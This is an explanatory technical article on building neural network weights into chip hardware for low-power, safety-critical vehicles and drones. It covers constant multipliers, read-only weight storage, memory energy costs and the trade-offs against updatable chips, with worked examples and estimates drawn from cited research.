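# Neural networks built into hardware for low-power, safety-critical systems such as cars and drones

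## What it means to build a neural network into a chip

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image or a second of sound, into an output, such as a list of the objects in view. The output depends on the input and on the network's weights, a large set of numbers. Engineers set the weights by training, in which a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers. Inference means running the trained network on new input. Cars use neural networks to find lanes, other vehicles and pedestrians. Drones use them to avoid obstacles and estimate their own position.

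Most of these networks run as software. A processor reads the weights from memory and does the arithmetic, and the manufacturer can update the weights later. A manufacturer can instead fix the weights in a chip's circuits or read-only memory, so the chip runs the same network for its whole life. A hardwired chip needs less software and avoids much of the data transfer between memory and processor, which uses a large share of the energy of inference. However, nobody can correct the network after the chip is made, so fixing an error such as confusing parked trailers with road signs requires a new chip.

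### One neuron, worked through

Networks consist of small units called neurons. Take a neuron with three inputs, 8, 4 and 2, which might be the brightness of three pixels. Its weights are 0.375, −0.5 and 0, and it has a constant of 0.5 that it always adds. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

8 × 0.375 + 4 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0 + 0.5 = 3 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5

The neuron then applies a simple rule to the sum to get its output. A common rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron's output is 1.5. Engineers call each step of multiplying and adding to the running sum a multiply-accumulate, and inference consists mostly of these steps.

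A layer is a row of neurons that take the same inputs but weight them differently, and its outputs are the next layer's inputs. The number of weights grows quickly. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser of handwritten digits with 128 neurons in one layer and ten in the next, or about 100,000 weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, has eight billion.

Training usually produces weights of 16 or 32 bits each. Quantisation means storing weights and signals with fewer bits, which saves memory, circuit area and energy but introduces rounding errors. If training had set the first weight above to 0.39, a chip that stores weights in steps of one eighth would round it to 0.375, and the neuron would output 1.5 instead of 1.62. Designers can round after training, but training the network with the coarse numbers from the start allows fewer bits for the same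 accuracy. Using fewer bits can still reduce accuracy. In one comparison by Schulte and colleagues, it shrank a network that recognises house numbers in photographs from 53,000 logic elements to 31,000 and lowered its accuracy from 93.9% to 91.9%.

### Why reading weights costs energy and time

In an ordinary computer, most of a neural network's weights sit in a separate memory chip and must be moved to the processor to be used. Moving them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) puts an arithmetic operation on 45-nanometre chips at 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. On later 7-nanometre chips, a 32-bit operation uses 1.31 picojoules and the read still uses about 1,300, nearly a thousand times as much.

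That ratio somewhat overstates the case for hardwiring, because one 64-bit read can deliver eight 8-bit weights. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) cites a smaller ratio from measurements on older 65-nanometre chips, where an off-chip memory access uses about as much energy as 200 multiply-accumulates and an on-chip access uses about as much as six.

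This matters less the more often the processor can reuse a weight once it has arrived. A network for images typically applies the same few weights at every position in the picture, so a single read can serve thousands of multiply-accumulates. On the 65-nanometre figures, arithmetic uses more energy than the read once a weight is reused more than about 200 times. A language model that serves one user has to read nearly all its weights again for every token (a word or part of a word). Li (2025) calculates in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* that reading seven billion 16-bit weights at 20 picojoules a bit takes 2.24 joules per token, before any arithmetic. The energy argument for fixing weights is therefore much stronger for large language models that serve one user than for a drone's small vision network, which may fit into on-chip memory anyway.

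Reading the weights from memory also takes time. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) models a processor whose memory delivers 76.8 gigabytes a second. The modelled processor takes 184 milliseconds per token to run Llama 3.1 8B, and streaming the weights takes the largest share of that time. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels five and a half metres in 184 milliseconds.

*Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a chip for networks that control robots by turning camera images and instructions into movements. The chip would draw 3.9 watts when running the network 50 times a second. Memory reads would take 51% of the energy, even with each weight stored in only two to four bits, and the circuits that connect the chip to its memory would fill 76% of the silicon.

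### Degrees of fixedness

Several designs fall between ordinary software and a hardwired chip, and "AI chip" can refer to any of them. The table shows what an engineer can still change in each after the chip leaves the factory.

| Form | What can still change | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Software on a graphics processor | Weights, layers, number format, order of calculation | New files |
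| Loadable-weight chip | Weights, and any arrangement of layers that the chip's built-in operations can carry out | New files, often after recompiling the model |
| Reconfigurable chip (FPGA) with constant weights | The whole circuit, within the size of the chip | Generating a new circuit, which can take hours, and loading it |
| Hardwired chip | Only the parts that the designers left rewritable | For everything else, new masks (the plates that print a chip's layers) and a new chip |
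| Analogue device | The weights, if the material allows rewriting; otherwise nothing | Electrical pulses, or a new device |

A graphics processor is a general chip with many arithmetic units that work in parallel. An Nvidia H200 running Llama 3.1 8B can switch to a pedestrian detector as soon as the new files load. The software stack between the model and the processor includes the operating system, drivers, compiler output, runtime and scheduling code. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) points out that one long job on a graphics processor can block the others and that interrupting it has high overhead, which matters for any system with a deadline.

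Google's Tensor Processing Unit is the best-known loadable-weight chip, designed for neural networks in general rather than for a particular one. The first version had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units and left out the general-purpose features of an ordinary processor. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), it was flexible enough to run the networks of both 2013 and 2017. However, Xu and colleagues note that when a network needs an operation that a small chip of this kind lacks, the work falls back to another processor and the delay can increase sharply. Most neural network chips in cars and drones are loadable-weight chips.

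An FPGA is a chip full of small lookup tables and switchable wiring. Loading a configuration file makes it behave as a particular digital circuit, and *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) explains that an operator can replace that circuit remotely without making new silicon. If the designer builds the weights into the circuit as constants, the multipliers can be smaller. In binary, dividing by four or eight only requires shifting the wire connections by two or three places, so the neuron above can multiply an input by 0.375 by adding a quarter of it to an eighth of it. Li estimates that this takes 16 logic gates, compared with 250 for a multiplier that accepts any weight. The weight −0.5 needs a shift and a subtraction, and the weight 0 needs no circuit.

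Such networks are already used at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its CMS experiment has to decide within a few microseconds which particle collisions to keep, at 40 million a second. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) reports that one of its networks takes 50 nanoseconds and uses about 2% of an FPGA's logic. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that this network and a second one ran throughout 2024 and selected more than four billion events. There is less evidence for cars. Schulte and colleagues mention a prototype that labels the parts of a street scene in about 5 milliseconds, using less than 30% of an FPGA board's resources.

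Constant weights also have drawbacks. The tools that generate the circuits can fail on large networks. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) reports that every refit of its image detector needs a new configuration file, and that moving the weights to writable memory would allow updates during operation but lose the simplified multipliers. Some FPGA designs give up those multipliers to allow updates. A team at the DIII-D fusion experiment confirmed in hardware that its FPGA could load new weights while running (*FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D*, 2025). For safety purposes, such a design counts as a loadable-weight chip, even though it is built on an FPGA.

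A hardwired chip makes the same simplification permanent. The example on the market is the HC1 from the startup Taalas, which, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, "can only execute Llama 3.1 8B". Users can still set how much text the model takes in at once and load adapters, small sets of rewritable weights that adjust the fixed network's output. Taalas's Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company needs two months to put a new model into silicon. *HaShiFlex* (2025) instead fixes the layers that extract features from an image and leaves the final classifying layer rewritable, so the same chip could learn new categories from the existing features.

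A chip that keeps everything rewritable needs extra logic as well as memory cells. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026), a design study for superconducting circuits, estimates that it takes 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as a fixed design, plus weight storage. Superconducting logic is an unusual technology, so these ratios can't be assumed to hold for ordinary silicon.

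An analogue device multiplies through the physics of its components. The current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, so if the voltage stands for the input and the conductance for the weight, the current is their product. Where several resistors feed one wire, their currents add up without any extra circuitry. Trejo Pizzo (2025), in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, works out a design on paper with resistors that electrical pulses can reprogram. Their conductance is also subject to noise and drift, so a weight can change slightly without being reprogrammed. The arrays of this type built so far are small. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, give about a million weights for the largest single array and fewer than 100 million for a whole chip. They propose a block of glass whose internal structure holds the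 weights and bends light accordingly. Such a block has not been built, and its weights could not be changed once it was made.

Engineers have explored hardwired inference since the 1980s. Wright and colleagues argue that it now makes sense because one large model can handle many tasks that each used to need their own network. They also argue that manufacturers could release a new chip about once a year. That schedule suits data centres better than cars, which often stay on the road for more than a decade.

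### What the software does in a vehicle

In a car or drone the software stack has duties beyond starting the calculation, and a chip without software either has to take them over or leave them to something else:

- Scheduling decides which job gets the processor and when, so that obstacle detection never waits behind a map download.
- Input checks catch a frozen, black or late camera frame before it reaches the network.
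- Logging keeps a record of inputs and outputs, which investigators need after a crash.
- Diagnostics test the hardware at start-up and during use, store error codes for the workshop and can switch the vehicle to a simpler fallback.
- Update code loads new weights, checks that they come from the manufacturer and restores the old ones if something goes wrong.

Fixed circuits simplify some of this. A network built as a fixed pipeline can finish in the same number of clock cycles every time, which leaves little to schedule, and fixed weights need no update code. The system still needs input checks, logs and diagnostics, which engineers must build as extra circuits or run on another processor.

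In practice, a hardwired network nearly always works alongside another processor. Wright and colleagues expect fixed hardware to need programmable hardware to direct it to particular tasks. In Li's design, the hardwired chip would draw 1.1 watts, while the ordinary processor that handles the rest of the language model would draw 5 to 10. Car electronics already mix the two kinds of circuit. In *A Lightweight Multi-Attack CAN Intrusion Detection System on Hybrid FPGAs*, Khandelwal and Shreejith (2024) put a network that detects attacks on a car's internal wiring into the reconfigurable part of a chip. Ordinary control software runs beside it, and the whole system draws 2.0 watts. Their network runs on a ready-made accelerator with loadable weights, so it shows how the parts can share a chip but provides little evidence about fixed weights.

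### The network, the chip and the vehicle

"The chip is safe" can refer to the network, the chip itself or the vehicle's control system. The network is the function, with its layers and weights, and the chip is the device that computes it. The control system combines the result with other sensor readings and decides whether to brake or turn. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.6 for a pedestrian ahead. With the same network and chip, a control system that brakes at 0.5 stops the car, while one that brakes at 0.7 drives on.

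Testing whether a circuit computes the intended network does not show whether the network's outputs are useful. The CMS physicists compared their FPGA circuit with an independent emulation of the network at four score thresholds, and the decisions agreed perfectly, which is good evidence that the circuit computes the network correctly. To check whether high scores pick out sensible collisions, they had to look at the recorded data, in which known particles such as the Z boson stood out clearly.

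A vehicle can therefore be unsafe because a part malfunctions, or because the network gives a wrong output even though every part works as built. For example, if a stray particle flips the sign of the first weight in the neuron above, 0.375 becomes −0.375, the sum becomes −4.5 and the output drops from 1.5 to zero. A network with no malfunction might still be wrong because its training images contained few cyclists at dusk. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even without a malfunction.

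Random faults and mistakes in the network also need different remedies. A second chip that repeats the calculation will expose most random faults, since two chips seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. It won't expose a mistake in the network, because both chips run the same network and will miss the same cyclist. Hardwiring the weights removes the rewritable cells in which their bits could flip, although inputs and running sums can still be corrupted in the circuit. It also builds any mistake in the network into every chip made from the same masks.

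## Circuit designs that turn weights into wiring

A multiplier built for one fixed weight is smaller than one that accepts any weight, but the chip then needs a separate multiplier for every weight in the network. Much of the work on hardwired chips goes into fitting all those circuits on the chip.

### Multiplying by a constant

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication. For every 1 in the weight, the circuit adds a copy of the input, shifted to match the position of that 1. Multiplying by 7 (111 in binary) means adding the input, twice the input and four times the input. A general multiplier needs adders for every position, because any bit of the next weight could be a 1. A circuit for 7 alone needs two adders, or one if the designer writes 7 as 8 − 1 and subtracts. According to Li, such subtractions save 30–40% of the adders on average. The design also rounds weights smaller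 than 1/64 to zero and leaves out their multipliers, which removes 15–25% of the weights in a typical quantised model.

In Li's model of a 28-nanometre chip, a multiply-accumulate unit takes 243 logic gates with a fixed weight and 1,180 with a general multiplier. That comparison seems to overstate the saving, because elsewhere Li gives only 250 gates for a general multiplier. Adding the same running-sum circuit and register brings that to about 340 gates, which would make the fixed version only 1.4 times smaller. Li's own cautious estimate, which allows for the wiring between gates, is 1.6 times.

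An FPGA test gave a similar ratio. A neuron with 64 fixed weights took 788 lookup tables, and one with 64 general multipliers took 1,425. The result reversed when Li moved to a small network with 16,384 weights. The fixed version needed 170,502 lookup tables, three times as many as the FPGA had, while the conventional version needed 11,309 and fitted easily. At 22 lookup tables each, 16,384 general multipliers would take about 365,000, so the conventional version must reuse a much smaller set of multipliers with different weights. Fixed multipliers can't be reused this way. They all calculate at once, which makes the chip fast, but they take up the space whether or not the vehicle needs the speed.

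### From shifting to plain wiring

A weight that is a power of two needs no adder, because multiplying by it only shifts the bits. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and multiplying it by 1/4 shifts the bits two places to the right, giving 0011, or 3. A chip with loadable weights can also multiply this way, but the next weight may require a different shift, so the chip needs a shifter, a bank of switches that sets how far the bits move. With a fixed weight the distance never changes, so the designer can leave out the switches and build the shift into the wiring.

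*HaShiFlex* applies this to MobileNetV2, a compact network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Every weight must be zero or a power of two, so 0.375 must become 0.25 or 0.5. After retraining with these weights and 8-bit signals, the network's accuracy fell from 72% to 68%. Shorter signals would allow smaller adders, but accuracy dropped to 66% with seven bits, to 56% at best with six, and to 0.23% with five, which is close to guessing.

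With the multipliers gone, adders take up nearly all the area. Summing the products for a neuron with 320 inputs takes 319 adders, which get wider as the sums grow. Deleting a weight deletes its adder, so the area shrinks in proportion to the weights removed. *HaShiFlex* reports that the network could lose 60% of its weights before accuracy fell noticeably, and that removing them reduced the estimated area from 549 to 219 square millimetres. A graphics processor gains less from deleted weights because it can skip them only in a regular pattern of two in every four.

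Even 219 square millimetres is a lot for a compact network. An image network applies the same weights at every position in the picture, and *HaShiFlex* gives each position its own adders. The final layer's 1.28 million multiply-accumulates equal 0.4% of those in the layers before it, so the full design has circuits for about 320 million multiply-accumulates. With all these circuits, the fully fixed version could process four million images a second, while a car camera delivers perhaps 30 to 60 a second. For a vehicle, a designer could build the circuit for one position and pass the picture through it piece by piece, which would take far less area but would need memory for intermediate results.

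The speed figure also assumes a link that delivers 607 gigabytes a second, because the speed of the fully fixed version is limited by how fast it can load pictures. The claimed 20-fold advantage over a graphics processor, for the version with a rewritable last layer, relies on the processor's results for ResNet-50, a much larger network. A fairer comparison is with Google's Edge TPU, a small loadable-weight chip that takes 2.6 milliseconds to run MobileNetV2 with all its weights. *HaShiFlex* reports a calculated time of 3.3 microseconds for its design, about 800 times less. At 30 frames a second, however, a new picture arrives only every 33 milliseconds, so the Edge TPU is already fast enough. A drone designer would care more about energy, for which the paper gives no figure.

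### Counting before multiplying

Large language models have too many weights for this approach. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, consider GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion four-bit weights. Constant multipliers for all these weights would cover 176,000 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process, the area of about 200 of the largest chips a factory can print.

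Their alternative relies on the fact that a four-bit weight can have only 16 values. Many inputs to the same neuron therefore share a weight, and the circuit can add those inputs first and multiply once:

ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃ = a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Take a neuron with eight inputs, 3, 8, 5, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 4, and the weights 0.5, −0.25, 0.5, 0.75, −0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and −0.25. The ordinary method multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

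1.5 − 2 + 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 + 3 + 4.5 − 1 = 9

This takes eight multiplications and seven additions. The other method first groups the inputs by weight:

| Weight | Inputs with this weight | Sum of inputs | Sum × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 5, 6 | 14 | 7 |
| −0.25 | 8, 4, 4 | 16 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 2, 6 | 8 | 6 |

The total is again 7 − 4 + 6 = 9. The calculation still takes seven additions, five within the groups and two at the end, but only three multiplications. A GPT-oss neuron with 2,880 inputs needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

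The additions also become simpler, because the inputs arrive one bit at a time, lowest bit first. At each step, the circuit counts how many wires in a group carry a 1. In binary, the inputs 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110. Two of them have a 1 in the lowest place, two in the middle and two in the highest, so the sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 14. The drawback is that an eight-bit input takes eight steps.

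In this design the weights exist only as the routes of metal wires. Every neuron has the same 16 regions, one for each weight value, and a wire in the upper layers of the chip takes each input to the region for its weight. The transistors underneath are the same for every model, so a new model needs new masks only for those upper layers. The designer can't know in advance how many inputs will share each value, so every neuron has spare capacity, with 3,392 counter inputs for 2,880 signals.

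Liu and colleagues laid out a block of 131,072 weights using both the wiring method and constant multipliers, and compared the area of each with that of ordinary on-chip memory for the same weights. The wiring method took 0.95 times the area of the memory. Constant multipliers took 14.3 times the area, and their leakage current made them less energy-efficient than the wiring method. The memory figure leaves out the arithmetic circuits that a loadable-weight chip would also need, so it understates that chip's total area. Even so, giving every weight its own multiplier can make a chip much larger than storing the weights would.

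The complete 16-chip machine would produce 249,960 tokens a second, according to simulation. Liu and colleagues compare this with 45 tokens a second measured on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which is more than 5,000 times slower. However, the machine reaches that speed only when it works on 216 texts at once. Each text would get about 1,160 tokens a second, or 26 times the H100 figure. A car that runs one conversation or one driving model would leave most of the machine idle.

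### Weights in read-only memory

Compute-in-ROM saves area by storing the weights in dense memory cells that share arithmetic circuits. Wright and colleagues note that rewritable cells in such arrays can be more than ten times as large as read-only ones. Some recent designs allow only three weight values, −1, 0 and +1, so the circuit multiplies by subtracting, skipping or adding the input.

*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits two of these weights into one transistor. A transistor is a switch with two ends, and each end here stores a weight by connecting to one of three lines. To read the first weight, the circuit sets the lines at one end to zero volts for −1, a quarter of the supply voltage for +1 and half of it for 0. Switching the transistor on passes the connected line's voltage to the other end, where two comparators determine which of the three levels it is. To read the second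 weight, the circuit swaps the roles of the two ends.

The comparators set a small running-sum circuit to add the current input, subtract it or do nothing. Once all the inputs have passed, a shared set of adders combines the running sums. Because so many cells share the arithmetic circuits, these and the control logic together take up only 4.8% of the area. The design holds ten times as many bits per square millimetre as an earlier digital one.

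Its energy efficiency is less impressive. Zhang and colleagues' simulations give 20.8 trillion operations per joule at 0.6 volts and 5.2 trillion at 1.2 volts. In their comparison, Slim-Llama, a manufactured chip with rewritable weights, reaches 255.9 trillion on a 28-nanometre process, or 47.5 trillion when adjusted to 65 nanometres. They argue that their design still saves energy overall because it never reloads weights, an advantage that matters mainly for large language models.

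*Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) presents an open-source compiler that turns a published model with three-valued weights into a chip layout. The layout uses one transistor per weight. A tiny vertical connection joins each transistor to a "plus" line, a "minus" line or neither. To read a row of weights, the circuit charges all the lines and switches on that row's transistors, and each connected transistor drains its line. Only the vertical connections depend on the weights, and Pai changed nothing else when taking the same chip through the standard pre-manufacture checks with two different sets of weights.

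Changing only the connections can still introduce errors. In an early layout, the metal for a +1 touched the metal for a −1 in the next column and short-circuited two lines. The standard geometry check could not catch this because it allows metal to touch. Pai found the short circuit by extracting the circuit from the finished layout and comparing it with the one specified by the weights. Since such errors depend on which weights are next to each other, a manufacturer would have to repeat the comparison for every new model.

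The compiler also has to start from the exact weights that the developers tested. When Pai rounded the higher-precision version of a Microsoft language model to three values, 32 million of its 2,084 million weights differed from those in the released three-valued version. A chip made from the re-rounded copy would run a slightly different network, so Ankhdjet by default rejects a model whose weights are not already three-valued.

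Pai tried to fit two weights into each transistor on a 130-nanometre process, but concluded that the extra circuits for the in-between voltages would cancel the saving from using fewer cells. Supporting circuits take up most of the area anyway. For a model with 22 million weights, Pai estimates a total area of 285 square millimetres at 130 nanometres, of which the weights take 48.

Estimates of the chip area needed for larger models vary widely. Zhang and colleagues report 16.71 square centimetres for the weights of Falcon3-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on a 14-nanometre process. They probably meant square millimetres, because scaling their density from 65 to 14 nanometres gives 16.7 square millimetres. Pai estimates 213 square millimetres for the same model on a 7-nanometre process, including supporting circuits and working memory. That would fit on one chip, but the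 chip would be large for a small drone.

### Where the figures come from

None of these figures for hardwired designs comes from a manufactured chip. Pai's test chips, expected in 2027, are the closest to production. The table lists the main estimates and their baselines.

| Design | Process and type of evidence | Size | Speed or energy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, for Llama 2 7B | 28 nm, calculation | 3,680 mm² in eight chips, or 7,885 mm² with more wiring | 4.05 picojoules per operation | 201 picojoules, calculated for an Nvidia A100 |
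| *HaShiFlex*, for MobileNetV2 | 7 nm academic model, gate-level synthesis without a layout | 880 mm² for four copies with a rewritable last layer; 550 mm² for one fully fixed copy | 1.21 million images a second; 4 million if fully fixed | About 65,000 a second on an Nvidia H200, for ResNet-50 |
| Liu and colleagues, for GPT-oss 120B | 5 nm, layout of the main parts and simulation of the whole | 13,232 mm² in 16 chips | 36 tokens per joule | 0.035 tokens per joule, measured on an H100 |
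| Zhang and colleagues, for three-valued language models | 65 nm, simulation of a finished layout | 4.97 million bits per mm² | 20.8 trillion operations per joule | An earlier digital ROM design with 0.49 million bits per mm² and 38 trillion operations per joule |
| Pai, test chip with 2,048 weights | 130 nm, finished layout and simulation | 2.21 square micrometres per weight | 0.98–1.73 picojoules to read a weight, without the arithmetic | None |

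Li's energy baseline of 201 picojoules per operation includes 160 for fetching a weight from external memory each time. If a camera network fetched each weight once per picture and used it a thousand times, fetching would average only 0.16 picojoules per operation.

Li's area estimate also looks too small for the circuit. It allows about half a square micrometre per weight at 28 nanometres. In *HaShiFlex*, the adders alone take about two square micrometres per weight at 7 nanometres, where circuits are much smaller. Li based the area on the density of read-only memory, which leaves no room for a separate shift-and-add circuit for each weight.

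### Fixed and rewritable weights in the same network

Most of these baselines differ from the hardwired design in several ways, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from fixing the weights. Damgov, Kunori and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Real-Time SiPM Pulse Deconvolution*. Their network finds overlapping light pulses in a particle detector's signal. Each input is a series of 80 measurements over 16 nanoseconds. They prepared the same network for an FPGA with fixed weights and with rewritable ones, and then for an ASIC, a custom chip, with rewritable weights.

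| Version | Time between inputs | Delay from input to result | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA, fixed weights | 1.24 microseconds | 1.31 microseconds | 8,778 lookup tables |
| FPGA, rewritable weights | 6.52 microseconds | 6.72 microseconds | 9,663 lookup tables |
| 28 nm ASIC, rewritable weights | 0.21 microseconds | 2.23 microseconds | 0.0185 mm² |

On the FPGA, fixing the weights made the network five times as fast but saved only 9% of the lookup tables. The planned detector will have to process about 500,000 signals a second, and the FPGA could handle 810,000 with fixed weights but only 150,000 with rewritable ones. With a larger network, fixing the weights cut the time between inputs from 21.33 to 2.27 microseconds, a factor of nine, and again saved 9% of the lookup tables.

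The ASIC could handle 4.8 million signals a second with rewritable weights, six times as many as the FPGA with fixed weights. It does this by processing about 11 signals at once, but each signal takes longer to pass through than on the FPGA. For emergency braking, the delay from input to result matters more than the number of signals processed per second, although both chips' delays are much shorter than the interval between camera frames.

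These numbers are all estimates from design software, and Damgov and colleagues warn against directly comparing clock cycles between the FPGA and ASIC tools. They did not design an ASIC with fixed weights, so their study doesn't show how much faster one would be. They prefer rewritable weights because physicists will need to retrain the network as conditions in the detector change. For a vehicle maker, the results suggest that moving from an FPGA to a custom chip can increase throughput more than fixing the weights does. The relevant comparison for a hardwired chip is therefore a custom chip with loadable weights, which could be fast enough and still accept corrections.

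### What hardwiring does not remove

Activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, change with every input, so they can't be fixed in the wiring as weights can. The chip must either store them or carry them directly to the next circuit. *HaShiFlex* carries them directly and has to store only 1,280 values before the last layer. A chip that calculates one layer at a time would have to store 802,816 values after a single early layer. Carrying the values directly saves this memory but requires a separate circuit for every layer and every position in the picture.

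Language models and many newer vision models also use attention, which compares the current token with all earlier ones. To avoid recalculating the earlier tokens each time, the chip stores their intermediate results in a cache that grows with the text. Wright and colleagues point out that attention multiplies activations by other activations, so there is no fixed number to build into the circuit. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the hardwired part uses only 77 of the 308 watts each chip draws. Most of the rest goes to the cache, the connection to external memory and the links between chips. The hardwired share is low partly because GPT-oss uses only 4 of its 128 expert blocks for each token.

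Attention can also limit the system's speed. In Li's design, the hardwired chip takes 64 microseconds per token, but the attention steps run on a laptop processor and take 50 to 100 milliseconds. The whole system therefore produces only 10 to 20 tokens a second.

Zhang and colleagues reduce reads from external memory by keeping the earliest tokens on the chip, since the model reads those most often. With a text of 128 tokens, storing the first 32 this way cuts external reads by 43.6%. The on-chip memory loses its contents after about 64 milliseconds unless something reads or refreshes it. The design has no separate refresh circuit and relies on each new token to trigger a read. In a vehicle, a pause while the system waits for a sensor could erase part of the cache, so engineers would have to add a refresh or detect the loss.

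Sensor processing also stays outside the network. The *HaShiFlex* chip accepts only colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so another circuit has to convert the camera's raw signal and resize the picture. Accuracy fell sharply when 32 by 32 pixel pictures were enlarged to fit. If a carmaker changed cameras, the conversion would have to reproduce the format and quality that the fixed network was trained on.

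The output also needs further processing. The network by Damgov and colleagues gives a probability for each of 80 points in time, and a separate step finds peaks in these values to determine whether there were one or two pulses. A vehicle needs a similar step to turn the network's scores into a list of obstacles.

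## Energy and cost calculations for cars and drones

A hardwired chip pays off when the energy and parts it saves are worth more than the added cost of design, masks and any replacement models. The energy saving depends mainly on how often a conventional chip would reuse each weight after fetching it. The cost per vehicle depends on how many vehicles share one design.

### The energy formula

The energy for one inference is roughly:

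energy = multiply-accumulates × energy per multiply-accumulate + bytes moved × energy per byte

The bytes moved include weights and activations. Hardwiring removes the weights from the second term and can also lower the energy per multiply-accumulate.

Older estimates for off-chip memory are 20 to 40 picojoules per bit, but current memory uses much less. For LPDDR5X, a recent low-power type, *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* derives 5.5 picojoules per bit from manufacturers' data, with 3.4 for the memory chip and 2.1 for the processor's interface and memory controller. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* uses a figure of 7 picojoules per bit. Li estimates that reading seven billion 16-bit weights takes 2.24 joules per token, which falls to 0.62 joules at 5.5 picojoules per bit.

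*IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites 0.39 picojoules per 8-bit multiply-accumulate on a 28-nanometre chip. Fetching one 8-bit weight from LPDDR5X memory takes 44 picojoules, enough for about 113 multiply-accumulates. On a 7-nanometre chip, an 8-bit multiplication takes about 0.07 picojoules, so one fetch uses as much energy as more than 600 multiplications.

### How often a chip uses each weight

Dividing a network's multiply-accumulates by its number of weights gives the average number of times it uses each weight per fetch. A language model that writes one token at a time for one user uses each weight about once. MobileNetV2 has 3.4 million weights and needs about 300 million multiply-accumulates per image, so it uses each weight about 88 times on average.

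Two robot networks fall in between. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 controls robots with an action network that runs four times per decision and applies each weight about 52 times per run. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (2026) describes a network that locates the gates of a race course from a palm-sized drone. The network has 6 million weights and takes 318 million steps per picture, so it uses each weight 53 times on average.

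The table gives the formula's results for all four. The calculations assume that weights are 8-bit, that each weight is fetched from LPDDR5X once per run, and that the arithmetic is done in 28-nanometre hardware. They leave out activations.

| Network | Uses per fetch | Arithmetic | Reading weights | Share spent on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one token | 1 | 3.1 millijoules | 352 millijoules | 99% |
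| GR00T N1.6 action network, one run | 52 | 16.8 millijoules | 36.5 millijoules | 69% |
| Drone racing network, one picture | 53 | 0.12 millijoules | 0.26 millijoules | 68% |
| MobileNetV2, one picture | 88 | 0.12 millijoules | 0.15 millijoules | 56% |

If hardwiring removed the reads and changed nothing else, Llama would need less than 1% of the energy, while MobileNetV2 would still need 44%. With 7-nanometre arithmetic, the shares for the smaller networks would be higher, but hardwiring would save the same number of joules.

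The average for MobileNetV2 combines layers that reuse their weights at very different rates. The final layer holds 1.28 million weights, more than a third of the total, and uses each one once per picture. The earlier layers use theirs about 140 times. *HaShiFlex* keeps the final layer rewritable, so it gives up the energy saving on the weights where fixing them in hardware would save the most per step.

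Most of the saving disappears when the weights fit into on-chip memory. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* puts the energy of a 32-bit read from one megabyte of on-chip memory at about 7 picojoules, or 1.75 picojoules per 8-bit weight. If each weight is used 88 times per read, that adds 0.02 picojoules to each step, about 5% of the energy used for arithmetic. MobileNetV2 would need 3.4 megabytes, and larger memories use more energy per read, but even tripling the energy per read would add only 15%.

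If ten of a car's cameras feed the same network, the chip can also save energy by fetching each weight once and applying it to all ten pictures. MobileNetV2 would then use each weight 880 times per fetch, and reading the weights would take 11% of the energy. It is unclear how often this works in practice. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a robotaxi computer that handles 13 cameras but often runs in "low-batch regimes", meaning that few inputs pass through a network at once.

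Hardwiring the weights does not reduce the energy used to move activations, which can be nearly as much as the energy used to fetch weights. One early layer of MobileNetV2 produces 1,204,224 values. Writing them to external memory and reading them back would take about 106 microjoules if a write takes as much energy as a read, compared with 150 microjoules to fetch all the network's weights.

### What the formula leaves out

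Working chips use far more energy than the formula predicts. In *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance*, Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) run an obstacle-avoidance network on GAP8, a low-power chip with nine general-purpose cores. Networks of this kind need about 40 million steps per picture, which would take 16 microjoules at the 28-nanometre figure. The chip uses 3 to 4 millijoules, about 200 times as much. Part of the gap may come from a less efficient manufacturing process, but a general-purpose core also uses energy to fetch instructions and move activations.

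A specialised chip avoids much of that overhead even if its weights remain loadable. In *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models*, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, used 543 millijoules above its idle power to run the GR00T action network with weights of two to four bits. In simulation, the proposed loadable-weight chip used 78 millijoules with the same weights. Memory reads use about 40 of those millijoules, and standby power for the memory adds roughly 3 more. Replacing the Thor with the specialised chip would save 465 millijoules, and fixing the weights could save about 43 more, not counting any savings in the arithmetic.

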